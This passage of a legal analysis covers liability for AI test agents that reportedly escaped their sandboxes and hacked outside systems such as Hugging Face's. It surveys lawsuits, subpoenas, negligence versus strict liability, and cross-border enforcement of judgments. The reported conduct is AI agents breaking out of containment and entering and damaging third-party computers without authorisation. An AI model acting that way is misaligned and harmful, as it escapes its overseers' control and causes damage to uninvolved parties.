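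LASST was not hacked, so it cannot sue directly under the hacking law. It is suing instead under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a claimant challenge business practices that break other laws. According to *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face* (Constantin, 2026), the group bases its right to sue on the staff time and money it diverted to deal with the hack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, which makes this one more plausible.

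LASST wants an injunction against "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorisation. It does not seek damages, which the Unfair Competition Law would not provide. Almost everything the injunction would forbid is already illegal, and an escape that nobody at OpenAI knew about might not breach it. But breaking a court order can bring penalties for contempt, and LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz that an injunction could push the industry to change how it develops AI. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

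California's own suit, filed on 16 November, combines the Unfair Competition Law with a claim of public nuisance, an old doctrine against conduct that endangers the community. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI deceived the public about its safety. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state is seeking penalties of 2,500 dollars per violation and the return of money that people and organisations lost. Restitution may not help a hacked company much, because under this law it normally returns money the defendant received, and the cost of rebuilding a server never went to OpenAI.

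The suit followed a dispute over evidence that California had subpoenaed from OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). In its complaint, the state described OpenAI's response as "just a smattering of publicly available information" together with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI answered that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

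The attorneys general of fifteen other states had written to OpenAI earlier, in a letter dated 3 August (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They asked the company to preserve eleven categories of material and warned of court sanctions if it did not. The letter, which was not a court order, also told OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and stop its advanced hacking tests until it could show that it ran them safely.

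Alabama followed with a subpoena, which the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced on 24 August. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) makes 16 requests, including that OpenAI identify every network, account and computer involved in the July intrusion and produce documents showing all the damage to any person. A European victim would want this information because it could reveal which countries the four cloud regions were in. The victim could ask Alabama for the answers, but Alabama has no duty to share them.

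| Action | Legal basis | What it seeks | Publicly known stage, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter from 15 states, 3 August | Possible breaches of consumer and privacy law | Preserved records, a halt to the tests | No joint lawsuit |
| Alabama subpoena, 24 August | Deceptive trade practices law | Documents and written answers | Investigation |
| LASST suit, 29 September | Unfair competition, based on the hacking law | Injunction | Pending, OpenAI contests it |
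| California suit, 16 November | Unfair competition, public nuisance | Court orders, restitution, profits, penalties | Pending, OpenAI contests it |

No company whose systems OpenAI's or Anthropic's test agents entered is known to have sued for damages. Hugging Face, which has the most obvious claim, chose to negotiate in public. Constantin's *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026) reports that it asked OpenAI for the agents' complete records and $100 million worth of computing power, and that OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) describes chief executive Clement Delangue's aim as "radical transparency". On 31 July, however, Delangue argued that victims should be able to sue AI companies over such intrusions, as Boursorama's *Incident OpenAI* (2026) reported. Under the federal statute's two-year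 deadline, Hugging Face has until about July 2028 to sue.

### Negligence or strict liability

To prove negligence, the booking company would have to show what a reasonably careful laboratory would have done, that this one fell short, and that the failure caused the damage. Earlier escapes help to show that the risk was foreseeable. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicts that companies using advanced agents will more widely be expected to have reasonable protective measures in place.

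Under strict liability, the laboratory would pay even if it had been careful. The idea goes back to *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), in which a mill owner's new reservoir burst through old mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine. The owner had not been careless, but the English judges held him liable because he had brought something onto his land that was likely to do damage if it escaped. American courts apply a related rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting.

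An agent that escapes a sandbox is an obvious comparison, but the American rule generally requires a high risk of serious harm that reasonable care cannot remove. The laboratory would argue that a properly sealed test is safe, and that an escape shows at most that someone sealed it badly. That defence comes close to admitting negligence.

Fairness is one reason to prefer strict liability. The booking company gained nothing from the test and had no say in it. California's attorney general argues that the public "should not be forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments. Under strict liability, the company also would not have to reconstruct a laboratory's internal decisions from records that only the laboratory holds.

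Steven Shavell, a Harvard law professor and economist, set out an economic argument for strict liability in 1980. Negligence encourages people to do a risky thing carefully, whereas strict liability also makes them consider how often to do it. Suppose that even a careful hacking test has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an escape that costs outsiders 900,000 euros, or 900 euros per test on average. Under negligence, a careful laboratory pays none of this, so it will run a test that is worth only 500 euros to it. Under strict liability, it would not run that test, because it would expect to pay 900 euros in damages.

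One argument for negligence over strict liability is that hacking tests also benefit outsiders. The EU AI Act requires laboratories to test their most capable models, and the results help defenders. A laboratory that must pay for every accident may test less, or say less about what went wrong. Negligence also takes better account of other people's mistakes, such as the open connection that an outside firm supplied in Anthropic's incidents. A general rule of strict liability for AI agents would cover both a laboratory with billions in revenue and a florist whose AI purchasing agent got into a supplier's files by mistake.

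Strict liability seems right when a company switches off a model's safeguards and sets it to hack. Few companies do this, they choose when to do it, and they can insure themselves or set money aside. Negligence suits ordinary agents better. Italy's rule on dangerous activities is a workable compromise, because the company, which holds the records, has to prove that its precautions were adequate.

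The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes software developers liable for defects without proof of fault. But only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses, including the destruction of data they did not use for work. The booking company therefore cannot claim, and the directive does not cover an unreleased model because it is not on the market. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate directive that would have made it easier to prove fault against AI companies. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic treats liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question.

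### Collecting the money

Collecting on a judgment is fairly simple within the EU, because Brussels I Recast makes one member state's judgment enforceable in the others without a separate approval procedure, even against a defendant from outside the EU. The booking company could take a Frankfurt judgment to Ireland and seize the laboratory's shares in its Irish subsidiary.

If the laboratory has too little property in Europe to pay the damages, the company has to enforce its judgment in California. No treaty obliges American courts to recognise a European judgment, but most states, including California, have adopted a uniform law that favours recognition of final money judgments. The law does not cover fines, penalties or injunctions. If a German court ordered the laboratory to stop its tests, the company would need to persuade a California judge to respect the order as a courtesy, or bring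 a new case there.

California courts also check whether the foreign court had a proper basis for hearing the case. They will normally accept that it did if the laboratory argued the merits there without objecting to the court's jurisdiction. If the laboratory stayed away, the company would need to show that the laboratory's links with Germany meet American standards of fairness. The laboratory sells a chatbot in Germany, but the claim does not arise from those sales, and nobody aimed the agent at Frankfurt. The same lack of intent that hinders a criminal case could therefore make a European judgment hard to collect in America.

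The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 is meant to make court judgments easier to enforce in other countries. It has bound Ukraine and the EU (except Denmark) since September 2023, Uruguay since October 2024 and the United Kingdom since July 2025. A few smaller European states have also joined. The United States signed it in 2022 but has not ratified it.

American ratification would do little to help the booking company. For harm outside a contract, the convention covers only judgments about death, injury and damage to tangible property, and only if the act that directly caused the harm took place in the country whose court gave the judgment. Wiped data is probably not tangible property, and the laboratory acted in San Francisco. The judgment might qualify on another ground, such as the laboratory having argued the merits without contesting jurisdiction, but the laboratory can choose whether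 to contest it.

The same limits apply between countries that have joined the convention. If the agent had come from a laboratory in London, a Frankfurt judgment would probably not qualify, and the company would have to rely on older treaties or English common law. It would do better to sue where the laboratory keeps its money. For the Viennese company that means California, where it would also get discovery, but it would have to pay American legal fees and could not be sure that American statutes cover its European losses.
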